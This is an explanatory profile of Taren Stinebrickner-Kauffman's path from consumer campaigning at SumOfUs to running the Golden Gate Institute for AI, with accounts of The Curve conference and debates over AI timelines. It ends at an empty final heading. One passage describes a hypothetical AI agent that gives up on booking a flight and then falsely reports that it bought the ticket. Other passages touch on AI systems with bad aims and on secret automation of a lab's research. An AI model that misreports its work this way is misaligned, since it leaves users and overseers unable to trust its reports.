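# Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman and the Golden Gate Institute for AI

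## From online campaigning to AI advice for nonprofits

Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman is a campaigner and nonprofit executive who runs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank in San Francisco. She founded the consumer campaign group SumOfUs, now called Ekō, and later advised nonprofits on using chatbots and similar tools. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025) lists three founders of the institute: Stinebrickner-Kauffman; Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded the startup that became Google Docs; and Rachel Weinberg, who started the AI conference The Curve.

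By its own description, the Golden Gate Institute for AI publishes analysis for readers outside the field and holds meetings for AI companies, safety researchers, policymakers and academics, who shape AI from different directions and have few chances to talk candidly. The institute covers the speed of AI progress, the economic effects, the ways democratic institutions will have to adapt, and the spread of beneficial uses.

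Her views are of interest mainly because of her position. The institute wants to be the place leaders turn to when experts contradict one another, and whoever runs such a place has some say over which experts are heard. Her background is also unusual, since she spent most of her career in political and consumer campaigning and never worked as an AI researcher. However, Newman signs much of what the institute publishes, and she may not share his opinions.

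An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models.

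*Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, which Newman wrote in 2025 for the institute's newsletter, Second Thoughts, compares two forecasts to show how far timelines can diverge. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, superintelligence arrives in as little as three years. In a podcast interview, two researchers from Epoch AI placed AGI thirty years off. The disagreement is larger than the difference in years, because the longer forecast is for AGI, a lesser achievement than superintelligence. Stinebrickner-Kauffman now works on disputes of this kind, but she spent most of her career on unrelated work.

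### SumOfUs

Stinebrickner-Kauffman began in online organising. Personal Democracy, which runs conferences on technology and politics, lists early work at Avaaz, a global petition group, at its Australian counterpart GetUp, and at the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. The recruitment firm Bridge Partners' *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman* adds MoveOn, which campaigns for progressive causes in the United States, and the Alliance for Climate Protection. Avaaz, GetUp and MoveOn work in roughly the same way. They build a very large email list and ask the people on it to do something small and quick, usually sign a petition, then later ask some of them for money or something harder. They usually target politicians and governments.

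SumOfUs used the method against companies. Stinebrickner-Kauffman founded it in 2011, according to *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman*, Consumer Reports' profile of her as a member of its board. The group's stated aims, which SourceWatch copied in 2012, amount to her published reasons for starting it: governments that answer to citizens rather than corporations, fair treatment of workers, ethically made products, and the right of communities to protect their own environment. SumOfUs was an American 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax. An arrangement with a registered charity, the New Organizing Institute Education Fund, also let it take charitable money.

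SumOfUs had its first big success in gathering signatures within about two months, with a petition to Apple. In January 2012 the *New York Times* reported on harsh conditions in the Chinese factories that made Apple's products. Mark Shields, an Apple customer in Washington, had heard similar reports on the radio and started a petition on Change.org. SumOfUs ran its own. The organisers wanted Apple to produce a strategy for protecting workers in time for the iPhone 5 to be its first ethically made product, according to their press release, which Windy City Times (2012) printed the day before they handed the petitions over.

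More than 55,000 SumOfUs members had signed by then, a little more than a fifth of the 250,000-plus signatures on their petition and Shields's combined. It probably mattered more to the campaign that over 35,000 of the SumOfUs signers said they bought Apple products, and that over 20,000 of them used an iPhone. Stinebrickner-Kauffman used one too, and said so in the release. The campaign relied on customers' ability to affect Apple's sales, which factory workers in Shenzhen lacked. According to The World (2017), she told the BBC that paying a few extra dollars would be a small problem for Apple compared with what would follow if it "loses its lustre with ethical consumers". She also asked for independent audits of the factories, on top of Apple's recent decision to join the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions for member companies.

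On 9 February 2012 supporters took the signatures to Apple stores in Washington, New York, San Francisco, London, Sydney and Bangalore. ABC News' *Apple Targeted in DC Rally Over Ethical Manufacturing* (2012) credited Shields with inspiring the protests. Little more than a dozen supporters turned up in New York, and reporters far outnumbered them, according to AppleInsider's *Workers' rights petitions delivered to Apple's Grand Central store*. Sarah Ryan, one of the organisers, said that they had never meant to draw a large crowd, which is believable, since the delivery still gave news organisations a scene to film.

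Four days later, Apple announced in *Fair Labor Association Begins Inspections of Foxconn* (2012) that the association had begun special audits of the company's main assembly plants. Inspectors started that morning at Foxconn's complex in Shenzhen. They were to interview thousands of workers about pay, hours, safety and housing, publish their first findings in early March, and go on to two other suppliers. The completed audits would cover plants that assembled more than 90% of Apple's products.

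It is hard to say how much the petitions contributed to this. Apple did not mention them, and it had joined the association in January, before anyone delivered a signature. It was also under pressure from the *New York Times* article. The day after it appeared, Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, emailed staff to reject any suggestion that the company did not care. The audits' thousands of interviews could hardly have been arranged in four days, so the planning had probably begun earlier. But Shields had been gathering signatures in public since January, and the audits were close to what Stinebrickner-Kauffman had asked for, although a body that Apple had just joined was to carry them out. The petitions were probably one pressure among several. Stinebrickner-Kauffman's official biography as a Consumer Reports board member calls the group's campaigns "instrumental" in changes at Apple, Starbucks,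 Trader Joe's and Nestlé, but outside accounts of the Apple case support a weaker claim.

SumOfUs raised most of its money from the people who signed its petitions. Members' small donations made up around 85% of its funding, according to a copy of the group's Wikipedia article on iiab.live. Two anonymous donors also gave $595,000 in 2015, and a single anonymous donor gave $631,515 in 2016. If small donations still made up 85% of funding in 2016, the group's total income that year was at least $4.2 million.

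The group also campaigned through shareholder proposals. People who own enough of a company's stock can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting, where the board has to address it in front of investors. The vote seldom binds the company, but losing it, or even winning narrowly, is awkward for the board. A campaign group with a long mailing list can find shareholders among its members and ask the rest to sign a petition supporting their proposal. Consumer Reports credits Stinebrickner-Kauffman with pioneering this combination of shareholder activism and digital campaigning.

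SumOfUs drew criticism from opposite directions, some of it collected by InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center. David Zaruk, a former EU specialist in risk communication, called one of its German campaigns on pesticides anti-science, and a columnist in Canada's *Financial Post* made a similar complaint about its work on oil and gas. The anti-capitalist blog *Wrong Kind of Green* objected that the group asked corporations to behave better instead of trying to bring them down. That is a fair description of the strategy, whether or not it is a good objection, since the Apple campaign depended on people who liked their iPhones and meant to buy the next one.

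Stinebrickner-Kauffman ran the group for six years, until about 2017, when it had around 5 million members. In February 2023 it told supporters in an email from Wong (2023), *Huge win*, that it had changed its name. Ekō said it made the change because a "charming math-pun name" no longer suited an organisation with 20 million members and seven working languages. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Eko* (2021), a directory entry last changed in March 2026, lists 22.8 million members, so most of the growth came after she left.

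### Investing in political startups

She next worked for New Media Ventures, a nonprofit that invests in young organisations and companies with progressive aims. It had given SumOfUs seed money, and in 2017 it hired her as entrepreneur-in-residence, an adviser to the founders it supports. George writes in *Announcing NMV’s New President, Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman* that she helped to expand Swing Left, which works to elect Democrats, and Mijente, a Latino organising network. She was then a senior product manager at Change.org, which had hosted Shields's petition, and in 2019 she sat on New Media Ventures' investment committee.

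She became president of New Media Ventures in 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Her job was to raise money and decide where it went. When her appointment was announced, she warned in a statement that the pandemic could "destabilize our democracy" and "derail movements for change", and said that funders had a responsibility to prevent this. The fund had already backed nearly 90 founders by the time she took over, though its best-known investments, including the news site Upworthy and the voter registration group Vote.org, are often listed beside her name. She stepped down in 2022 but stayed on for a while as a senior adviser and, according to Hollyhock's *Former President of New Media Ventures, Taren Stinebrickner*, ran a consulting practice in "digital and political innovation".

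In *Building 21st Century Movements*, at the Progress 2015 conference, Stinebrickner-Kauffman used case studies of social movements to urge campaigners to become technological innovators themselves. Throughout these years she saw technology mainly as a tool for movements to use, and she treated generative AI the same way when it arrived.

### AI Impact Lab

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Stinebrickner-Kauffman, who was writing a novel, tried it and similar tools to get past writer's block. She then founded a consultancy, AI Impact Lab, probably in 2023. According to the company history on its website, she saw in the tools a "huge potential to transform mission-driven work". She also saw that teams with little time and few staff would struggle to follow such a fast-moving field, and she started the firm to help them.

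This is the closest thing to a stated reason for her move into AI. The history is written in the third person, and a note under it credits Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as co-author. Nobody outside the firm can tell which phrases are hers, though she published it as the story of her own company. The site also credited an image generator for its pictures and another program for her portrait. The credits also served as advertising, since beside each one the site invited readers to learn how the same kind of tool might help their own organisation.

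The firm sold four services to nonprofits and to companies with a social purpose:

- A landscape analysis was a study of how developments in AI might affect the client's field, and of what its competitors might do with them.
- An impact assessment looked for places where AI could make the client more efficient or more effective.
- Tool recommendations matched products already on the market to the client's needs.
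- Workshops and coaching taught the staff to use them.

The second of these, the impact assessment, was a search for gains at AI Impact Lab. The name is misleading for readers who come from AI policy, where it usually means a study of the harm a system might do to the people it affects.

The home page of AI Impact Lab had the same emphasis. It called chatbots "rapidly becoming indispensable business tools" and supported this with quotations from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and the business professor Ethan Mollick. Mollick advised everyone to try automating their own job, hand over the parts they hate, and build on whatever AI cannot do. The page also carried an endorsement from Ben Wikler, then chair of the Democratic Party in Wisconsin, so Stinebrickner-Kauffman was evidently drawing on the circles she had worked in for years. There is no record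 of how many clients she had or whether the advice helped them.

She also had a newsletter, *AI For Good*, on what generative AI would mean for mission-driven organisations. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counts 24 issues, all free. It lists two writers, Stinebrickner-Kauffman and someone identified only as "LN", so the first-person passages are probably but not certainly hers. Three issues from early 2024 show the newsletter's position.

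The year's first issue, addressed to leaders, was titled "Will you be too early on AI, or too late?", which allows that an organisation could move too soon. It opened with a guess that 2024 would be among the three most impactful years in the history of generative AI. That guess is the closest thing to an AI timeline from her consulting years, but it concerns how much would happen in one year, not when AI would reach any given ability.

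Another issue, headlined "ChatGPT Team: Upgrade now to protect your data", addressed many nonprofits' worry that confidential information typed into a chatbot might leak or end up in training data. It recommended ChatGPT Team, a paid plan for small groups that OpenAI had just launched with a promise not to train on customers' data by default. A third issue compared ChatGPT with its new rivals, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3, and announced that the newsletter had reached 998 subscribers. The newsletter seems to have ended with that issue, in about March 2024.

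All of this material presents AI as a set of products and focuses on the practical risks of using them in an office. That was reasonable for the audience, because a food bank that wants help with grant applications needs to know which subscription to buy, and a forecast of superintelligence would not help it choose.

### From using AI to asking where it is heading

By 2025 Stinebrickner-Kauffman was chief executive of an institute whose first listed subject is how fast AI will advance. She has not publicly explained the change. Her profile on the institute's newsletter describes her work as "Helping society navigate the AI transition" and mentions AI Impact Lab as a former venture. Newman introduces her in the newsletter as a partner. In his announcement in Second Thoughts, he writes that he started the institute because he was frustrated at being unable to make sense of what experts write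 about AI. He thanks her and Weinberg for collaborating on the post, but he describes the frustration in the first person singular and signs the post himself.

At AI Impact Lab, Stinebrickner-Kauffman's client was a single organisation that wanted to solve a practical problem with the models already on sale. The institute addresses policymakers, company leaders and civil society, and considers models that do not exist yet. It also calls itself nonpartisan, whereas SumOfUs picked a side and named the company at fault, and New Media Ventures funded one wing of American politics. The institute's description of itself comes from a recruitment notice by Silbergeld (2025), in *JOB*, which presents Stinebrickner-Kauffman as a longtime leader in "technology, democracy, and social innovation" and does not mention her background in Democratic politics.

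Helping people adopt beneficial uses of AI was AI Impact Lab's whole business, and it remains one of the institute's four subjects, listed last. Both organisations also start from the complaint that AI moves too fast to follow. AI Impact Lab offered its services to teams that could not keep up, and the Golden Gate Institute for AI says it is "impossible to keep up" with the subject as a whole.

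## The first Curve conference and the founding of the institute, 2024 to 2025

The institute grew partly out of The Curve, a conference that Rachel Weinberg founded and first ran in Berkeley from 22 to 24 November 2024. Weinberg was a co-founder and software engineer at Manifund, which channels donations to charitable projects, and was on that year's team for Manifest, a forecasting festival. Newman credits her alone with founding and running The Curve. Stinebrickner-Kauffman had no known part in the 2024 conference, as organiser or speaker.

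### The Curve in November 2024

The organisers sold sponsorships at $10,000 each, with Weinberg as the contact. Their pitch, The Curve's *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, described two and a half days of discussion among 150 people, nearly all of them invited. They wanted engineers from the leading labs, safety researchers, policy analysts, journalists, investors and grantmakers, with views ranging from "slow down" to "progress". Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025) reports that 220 people came.

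They met at Lighthaven, a former hotel that members of the rationalist community had turned into an event space. Many in that community have worried about AI for years. Two journalists who went, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, discussed the weekend in *Is Intel Cooked?* (2024), an episode of their podcast Hard Fork. In Metacast's transcript, Roose recalls a poster with timelines running to the year 2280, on which people stuck pins to show when they expected various things to happen. One was the first year in which AI lifts American economic growth above 10%. Another was a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun. Roose was surprised by how many people expected one in the 2030s or 2040s.

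One session was a debate on liability, or who should pay when an AI model causes harm. The subject was topical because California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that September. The conference also screened a forthcoming documentary about the bill. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, took part in the debate. Newman calls him a senior White House adviser, but he took that job later. Newman quotes Ball's praise for the conference but none of his arguments, and does not name his opponent.

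In another debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, faced one of the two people who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. This was probably Sayash Kapoor, the only one of the two on the institute's *Past editions* list of people who came in 2024 or 2025. Kokotajlo's opponent argued that AI is more or less a normal technology and will not transform the world as soon as most people in the room expected. Newton, who watched, joked that it felt like a choice between superintelligence in 2026 and superintelligence in 2028.

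Roose's favourite session was Kokotajlo's three-hour war game about a very rapid advance in AI. Each player took a role, such as the Chinese government, OpenAI, Elon Musk or the press. At each stage the players learned what AI could do and decided how to respond. In the game Roose watched, the player acting as Russia tried to steal the weights of a leading model, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. The player acting as Musk persuaded Donald Trump to nationalise Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and put Musk in charge.

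In *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly review of AI news, described a game in which he played Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman lost a power struggle on a roll of the dice, so Mowshowitz switched to playing Elon Musk. The game ended well for humanity, but only because another roll had given the AI systems good aims. He thought bad aims were far more likely in such a scenario, and expected that the same decisions would then end in disaster. The players agreed to pause development near the end, but he thought the pause was too loose to have worked.

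Newton found a question-and-answer session with Eliezer Yudkowsky the most memorable. Yudkowsky, who has warned for about two decades that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill or enslave everyone, took questions on the subject for about an hour. Mowshowitz, who also attended, shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, but he came away with a clearer idea of where they differ and with doubts about how Yudkowsky explains himself.

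It is harder to find out what people changed their minds about. Newman mentions that one participant, Nathan Young, listed such changes after talking to people from "tribes" he does not usually mix with, but Newman doesn't repeat any of them. Mowshowitz, however, says the war game convinced him that the temptation to hand decisions over to AI systems is even stronger than he had thought. The systems need only seem helpful, because anyone who refuses to rely on them expects to lose to a rival who does.

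He also reported that he had tried and failed to convince some people that an AI could become far more persuasive than any human, and he noted the irony.

Newton's main lesson, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (2024), was that critics outside the field tend to think AI is fake, while critics who build or study it tend to think it is real and dangerous. After the conference, he argued for the second view. Roose left with more respect for the safety researchers but criticized their messaging. People had warned that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would be dangerous, and it was not, so he thought the public would stop listening unless the warnings came with better evidence.

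Newton and Mowshowitz both noticed the absence of accelerationists, people who want AI to go faster. Mowshowitz later wrote in *Bending the Curve* (2025) that the organisers had billed the first year as accelerationists against doomers, who expect AI to end in catastrophe. That confrontation never happened. Newton could not remember hearing anyone say that AI development should speed up, and Roose thought that safety people were by far the largest group. Mowshowitz had good talks with Ball and others, but he did not hear the opinions that make him "want to yell and throw things". He partly regretted this, because he had hoped to learn the best arguments for them, and he took some of the blame for not pushing harder.

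### Newman's argument for an institute

Newman set out the case for the institute in the signed essay that announced it, in Second Thoughts in the spring of 2025.

He first argues that AI is moving too fast for experts to reach a consensus or for anyone else to keep up. Although he has worked in technology for forty years and spends a large part of each day following AI, he could not reconcile forecasts of three years with forecasts of thirty.

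He then argues that the confusion is dangerous because the stakes are high in both directions. AI could transform health care and give every child a personal tutor, but needless restrictions could prevent this. Without timely action, it could also put people out of work, help terrorists make biological weapons and make mass surveillance much easier. A government that cannot tell which risk to worry about may restrict AI needlessly or act too late. Newman believes that confusion is already causing "unnecessary fights and bad decisions", such as the failure to adopt basic transparency rules that would help inform later policy.

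He blames part of this on isolation among the many groups AI affects. Most people spend their time with others who share their field, opinions and incentives. Too little information passes between the groups, and he does not expect that to change unless someone arranges it.

So the institute's staff would pick a topic, choose the participants carefully, read up beforehand and run a discussion with a definite goal. They would publish the results where they could, in language outsiders could follow. Newman thinks the meetings and the writing support each other, since the people doing the work are best placed to explain it and have been eager to take part. His example is a post that came out of one such discussion, on human activities that AI was not yet good at. The newsletter's name reflects the same idea. The institute would wait for conflicting reactions to the news, then sort out what they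 had in common and why they differed, rather than try to be first.

The argument is weakest where it infers confusion from disagreement. A meeting should help if two forecasters disagree because neither has understood the other, but they may understand each other and still read the evidence differently. A company may also oppose a transparency rule because complying would cost it money. Newman mentions incentives among the things that people in a bubble share, but a conversation can reveal people's incentives without changing them.

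### The founders and their funding

Newman calls Weinberg his co-founder and says that Stinebrickner-Kauffman has joined them. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, the current conference page, names all three as the founding team. Both accounts can be true, since she may have joined before the project had properly started, but Newman's suggests that the idea came from him. He had been moving towards it for some time. In Roots of Progress Institute's *Steve Newman*, a profile from a writing fellowship, he says that he "fell down the AI rabbit hole" on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, in March 2023.

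As of April 2026 Stinebrickner-Kauffman, a co-founder with a background in campaigning and fundraising, was chief executive. Weinberg, the co-founder who started The Curve, was director of events, and Newman was chairman and president. Newman promised that both colleagues would write for the newsletter.

The Golden Gate Institute for AI aims to support leaders through what it expects to be a fast and risky transition to powerful AI. Its four subjects are the pace of AI, the economy, democratic institutions and beneficial uses. It describes the economic subject most fully, including how quickly people and businesses will adopt AI, what that will do to the economy, and how to spread the gains widely.

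None of the four is specifically about AI safety, although safety researchers were the largest group at the first Curve. Safety is part of the work on the pace of AI and on institutions, but the list as a whole would look familiar to economists and civil servants, which makes sense because the institute hopes to reach them.

The only large grant on public record comes from the Packard Foundation, which has given the institute $450,000 in core support. This money is for general running costs, such as salaries or rent, and isn't tied to a particular event or report. The amount equals 45 sponsorships at the 2024 conference's standard rate.

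### The case for and against convening

Newman expected readers to find his solution a little thin. In one of the essay's headings he asks, in effect, whether it is really just to get people talking. He answers that sometimes nobody does a thing because it seems too obvious. He says The Curve was "highly productive", several smaller events had also gone well, and people were enthusiastic.

That explains why there might be a gap for the institute to fill, but it does not show that filling it leads to better decisions. Newman's evidence for that is mostly praise from attendees. Roose said the conference felt like "history was happening". Eric Gastfriend, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, liked the mix of ideologies and found it surprisingly easy to talk to major figures. The podcaster Nathan Labenz said it had not felt like "an awkward Thanksgiving".

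The most useful testimonial is from Dave Kasten, an AI policy consultant, because it describes what he learned. He says he came away understanding in much more detail how Ball, Kokotajlo and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark see things from the inside. Newman hopes meetings will produce this kind of understanding, which is also relevant to Kasten's policy work.

However, the institute chose these quotations, and one of the people it quotes is not an outside judge. Misha Glouberman, a professional conference designer, called The Curve a "remarkable exception" to the usual thoughtless event. He may well be right, but in *Gathering a group of high-impact people for a conference or retreat?* he lists The Curve among the events he has helped with.

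Newton and Mowshowitz are better witnesses because they published criticisms along with their praise. Both thought the weekend was well worth their time. Mowshowitz also offers some evidence that people argue better in person. He met a participant named Anton, who disagrees with most people at such events and can be maddening online, and found him "totally reasonable and great". That is a real benefit, though people may also soften their disagreements out of politeness.

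A more serious problem is that a conference can mislead people about what experts think. The forecasts that puzzled Newman were decades apart. An official who took the people at the first Curve as a fair sample might have concluded, as in Newton's joke, that the experts were only two years apart. The organisers partly intend this narrowing. In their invitation to the 2025 conference, they wrote that everyone attending would expect AI to be a transformative technology, which rules out people who think it is mostly hype. Newton defended the first year's crowd on the grounds that many of them had predicted the rise of powerful neural networks more than ten years earlier and been right. That is a good reason to listen to them, but an institute that offers to explain disagreements also needs to hear from people who disagree with them.

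There is also little sign that the debates changed the participants' minds. By the following spring, Kokotajlo had co-written *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of *AI Snake Oil* had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which takes nearly the opposite view. Newman cited both works as examples of the contrasting ideas his institute would try to explain. A debate can still be worthwhile if the audience learns exactly where the two sides disagree, and Newman never promised consensus.

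Nobody seems to have measured any of this in 2024. The organisers could have asked people to place their pins on the wall on Friday and again on Sunday, to see whether two days of talk had moved their forecasts, and in which direction. Newman's argument is about bad decisions, so the real test would be whether the weekend led to better ones, but he has not named a law, company policy or research project that came out of it. He wrote about five months later, which was early to expect one, and it is always difficult to trace a decision back to a conversation.

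Most of the people who make those decisions will never go to The Curve. A few hundred guests can learn a great deal from one another in a weekend, but a state legislator or hospital head will benefit only if someone clearly writes down what the guests learned. Much of Newman's case therefore depends on what the institute publishes.

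## What the institute has published on the pace of AI

The institute's main essays on how fast AI will advance appear under Newman's name, and it is hard to find much that Stinebrickner-Kauffman has written or said on the subject since 2025. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Newman thanks her and nine others for suggestions on his series about the state of AI.

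She also interviewed Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*, at The Curve in 2025. The Golden Gate Institute for AI lists him under War Room, Steve Bannon's show. Allen strongly opposes surveillance and transhumanism, the project of using technology to surpass human limits, and he also opposes most AI. According to Second Thoughts' *What I Saw Around The Curve*, this was the most packed session of the conference. The interview does not show how soon she expects AGI.

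### Three forecasts

Newman promised in Second Thoughts to compare works that contradict one another. Three of them cover most of the dispute: *AI 2027*, the Epoch AI interview and *AI as Normal Technology*.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors built *AI 2027* in two stages. For the first few years, they relied heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" through computing power, better algorithms and benchmark scores, according to a passage from their appendix that dkalish quotes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. The second stage, recursive self-improvement, begins when AI can do AI research. Better systems then produce still better systems with little human involvement, and each round takes less time than the last. In the scenario, competition between the United States and China also removes many of the ordinary obstacles to using AI, and both countries set up special economic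 zones for the purpose.

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists three of the scenario's misses. He guessed that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He guessed that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

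The title *AI 2027* suggests more certainty about the date than its authors had. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of happening. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could match top people at virtually everything was 2028, while Lifland and a third author, Thomas Larsen, both said 2031. Newman's "three years" was their fast case.

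*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a separate discussion in which Ege Erdil, one of the Epoch researchers behind the thirty-year figure, gave a median of 30 to 35 years or more. But he was forecasting when the American economy would grow by more than 5% a year, presumably because AGI was in wide use. A model could do most office work in a test long before that, since companies would still have to buy it, learn to trust it and reorganise around it. Erdil and the other speaker rejected both economic models in which AI never transforms anything and those in which it makes human labour obsolete at once. According to the summary, they disagreed about dates mainly because they weighed particular AI abilities and historical patterns differently.

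Much of the contradiction that frustrated Newman comes from comparing a fast case with a median, and a technical achievement with an economic one. A large gap would remain even if everyone used the same measure, but nobody can tell its exact size from these figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to bring gradual change, as electricity and the internet did. One reason is that people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, however good it is. They also think human-level AI would have to learn from long contact with the real world, so a lab could not produce it just by making language models bigger. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In a follow-up essay from May 2025, listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, they argue that AI will not cross any threshold of ability that suddenly transforms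 the world.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, has an answer to the first reason. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire IT staff and security experts. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he considers the argument that an AGI could do that work itself and plan the training of the human staff. He thinks regulation is a very strong argument for a longer delay. But his answer assumes that AGI already exists, so it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason.

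### What the forecasters agree on

In 2025 both groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop that July at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

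Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the others at the organization that hosted the workshop, at The Curve and elsewhere, and they rewrote it until it represented their views. The authors do not credit the institute, which at most provided one of the places where they talked. If they talked there in 2024, the institute did not exist yet.

The authors use the term "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do nearly everything people do more quickly and cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that nothing would be normal if it arrived within a decade. Both points follow largely from the definition, so they are smaller concessions than they seem. If AI can't yet do everything people do, people still have work to move into when it takes over a task. Neither side had to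 change its mind about whether or when strong AGI will come.

The five forecasters agreed more about the next few years. All of them thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would beat the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet none would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A system can do well on average and still fail in ways no travel agent would, such as getting lost on the page, giving up and then reporting that it has bought the ticket.

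They interpret this mixture differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of the skills they are supposed to test, so a model could fix every bug in a test set and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that there is a gap between benchmark scores and practical skill but think it is smaller. They treat a few benchmarks made of AI research tasks as important evidence of how soon AI will automate that research. They also expect the unreliability to go away, probably within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to last much longer.

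They agreed more easily on policy. All of them think that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human aims, and that it should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions on its own. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical staff to follow what the labs are doing. They agree that governments should watch for a lab automating its own research in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, because improving a system's design does not remove the obstacles outside the lab. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong about the whole thesis if recursive self-improvement happens.

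That concession is probably the most useful part of the essay for someone choosing between the two views, because it describes a development that would count against one of them. The policy section is more useful to a legislator. Newman had complained that confusion among experts was holding up basic transparency rules, but in this section experts with opposite forecasts ask for the same rules, so a legislator who wanted audits would not have to decide first who was right about 2027.

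### Newman's "Is AI 2027 Coming True?"

In a spring 2026 post for Second Thoughts, Newman compared the scenario, then about a year old, with what had actually happened. He contrasted an "explosive" view, in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates enormously, with an "it's-complicated" view. People who hold the second view expect some combination of three things: AI's success on benchmarks and in coding may not carry over to messier work, adoption may be slow even when AI is useful, and AI may never become radically superhuman because the world is too complicated to master without trial and error.

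Newman used the forecasters' own figures. That February, Kokotajlo and Lifland had graded their scenario and found that things were moving about 65% as fast as they had predicted. Newman argued that this average hid the most important component, which they call uplift: how much AI is speeding up the development of AI. He reported uplift at only 17% of the prediction. He wrote that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which do not directly measure what AI can do in the real world.

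Newman concluded that good progress so far would not show that the rest of the scenario will arrive on schedule, because the two views' predictions don't differ until strong AGI. But he also wrote that a singularity, a change too fast and deep for people to foresee what follows, is almost certain within a few decades. A reader found this jarring, and Newman admitted he had not laid the groundwork for it in the post.

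Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that he had misunderstood the 17%. To illustrate their explanation with invented numbers, suppose that in April 2025 they thought AI was speeding up research by 13%, and predicted 25% by February 2026. In February, they estimate 15%. Uplift has risen by 2 points instead of the predicted 12, which gives a score of 17%. But if they now also think the April 2025 figure was really only 4%, then uplift has risen by 11 points, almost as fast as they predicted, from a lower start.

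The low score therefore mostly shows that AI was less useful to researchers in early 2025 than the forecasters had believed. (Lifland wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which does not fit the method he gives and is probably a slip.) He added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the uplift figure is an educated guess. Newman's point still holds in a weaker form, because if uplift starts lower and rises at the predicted speed, it reaches any given level later than predicted.

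Newman had made two other mistakes. He quoted Kokotajlo as admitting that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared, but Kokotajlo had said this about his 2021 scenario. Newman also put frontier lab revenue at 80% of the prediction, and Lifland explained that this figure was an average of revenue and company valuations. Valuations had scored 44%, so if it was a simple average, revenue must have scored about 116%. By the time of the comments, revenue was further ahead, and valuations were close to the $1 trillion that *AI 2027* gave for April 2026.

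Newman inserted two corrections and wrote that he should have contacted the forecasters before publishing. He had decided to build the piece around *AI 2027* only late in the writing, and by then he was not thinking about feedback. The lapse is odd for someone whose case for the institute is that experts and the people who explain their work should talk more. It affected the post's central evidence, but he corrected it quickly and publicly.

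Newman had mentioned that businesses can find it hard to fit AI into their work. In the comments, Lifland argued that such stories deserved little weight next to the growth in revenue, which suggested that many businesses were doing so quickly. Newman replied that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $60 billion a year was "crazy high" for such a young technology, but also "crazy *low*" for models as capable as the benchmark scores implied. He attributed the shortfall to trouble with integration, uneven abilities that benchmarks do not capture, and other friction.

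They can both be right, since Lifland was talking about revenue growth and Newman about the level of revenue. Revenue is in some ways better evidence than a benchmark score, because a business is unlikely to keep paying for a model that is good only at tests. But it can't settle the main question. Another reader pointed out that *AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that getting the first part right does not make the second likely. Newman concludes something similar.

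Lifland objected that if the two views made identical predictions until strong AGI, nothing that happened before then could be evidence for either, yet Newman spent much of the post looking for such evidence. Newman agreed that he had overstated the claim and changed the sentence to say that the predictions do not diverge "much".

### The forecasts in late 2026

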